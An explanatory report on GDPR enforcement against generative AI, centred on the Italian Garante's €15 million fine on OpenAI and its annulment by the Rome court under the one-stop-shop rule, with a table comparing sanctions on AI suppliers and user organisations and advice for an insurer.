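The best-known GDPR case about generative AI ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April after OpenAI agreed to cooperate.

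On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante;
- not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began;
- informed people inadequately about the use of their data;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

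OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision imposing the fine.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) based its judgment on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its sanction proceedings, the Irish authority confirmed OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment for GDPR purposes.

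The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which an authority must hand over a pending case if the company acquires an EU establishment before the final decision. According to the opinion, such questions arise "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court read this as a description of the usual case and saw no legal basis for treating completed breaches differently.

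The Court of Rome did not examine OpenAI's other objections. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's comment *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the outcome a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. By early December 2026 there was no public report of an appeal, though one may have been filed.

The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the result, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Under the court's reading, a foreign supplier under investigation can change its regulator by opening an EU office before the decision. The rule has a sound purpose, which is to prevent 27 authorities from reaching conflicting decisions about one product, but it works only if the lead authority then takes up the case.

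An insurer checking whether its supplier trained its model lawfully will find the annulled decision hard to use as evidence, because it no longer counts as an official finding of infringement, but the judgment did not clear OpenAI either. The insurer should record the decision, the annulment and the reason for it. The insurer also cannot use the one-stop shop in the same way, because a company with offices in only one member state deals with the authority there throughout.

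### Cases against suppliers and users

The Garante's decision was the only final GDPR sanction in Europe over the launch of ChatGPT, although authorities in several countries had opened investigations in 2023 (Christakis, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026).

Authorities have also secured changes without relying on fines. After Italy banned ChatGPT, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks within weeks. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices, an easier way to object and more technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over the training of the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts for it.

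The Garante has since fined other suppliers. In 2025 it fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reports that the company had a deficient privacy notice, wrote its DPIA and named an EU representative too late, and did not adequately protect minors.

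Organisations that only use generative AI are involved in proceedings less often than suppliers, and with milder results. The table compares the cases against suppliers with examples of proceedings that involved users.

| Organisation | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplier | €15 million fine, annulled |
| Luka | Supplier | €5 million fine |
| Character Technologies | Supplier | €158,000 fine |
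| DeepSeek | Supplier | Ban in Italy; Berlin authority reported its apps to the app stores |
| Meta | Supplier | Paused training, then changed its plans |
| X | Supplier | Agreed to stop using EU posts to train Grok |
| GEDI, an Italian publisher | Business partner of OpenAI | Formal warning in 2024 before it shared its archive |
| Municipality of Kerteminde | User | Investigation closed with a reminder |
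| Company before the Nanterre court | User | Pilot suspended until it had consulted the works council |

The list covers six suppliers and three other organisations. All three fines went to suppliers, and a court overturned one of them. The list is not exhaustive, and user organisations may have been fined elsewhere. Authorities do not publish every reprimand, and some withhold the names of smaller companies. Many incidents at user organisations also never become such cases, because a breach notification often ends with advice or no further action.

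Suppliers attract attention because one decision about them can affect millions of people, but companies that use their software can also be fined. In 2022 Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, for using software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded calls. The software was not generative, but the bank had bought it to improve customer service, as an insurer might. Hamburg's fine over unexplained credit card refusals also went to a user of software. The legal survey *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026) lists a GDPR case about an add-on for Slack and Teams that detected workers' emotions and stress.

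The Hungarian and Hamburg cases involved decisions about customers or inferences about their feelings, and none involved an employee using a chatbot to edit a letter. The insurer's CV tool, life insurance summaries and any mood feature therefore deserve the most care. A fine may not be the worst outcome, because Article 58 of the GDPR also allows an authority to order a company to stop using a tool.
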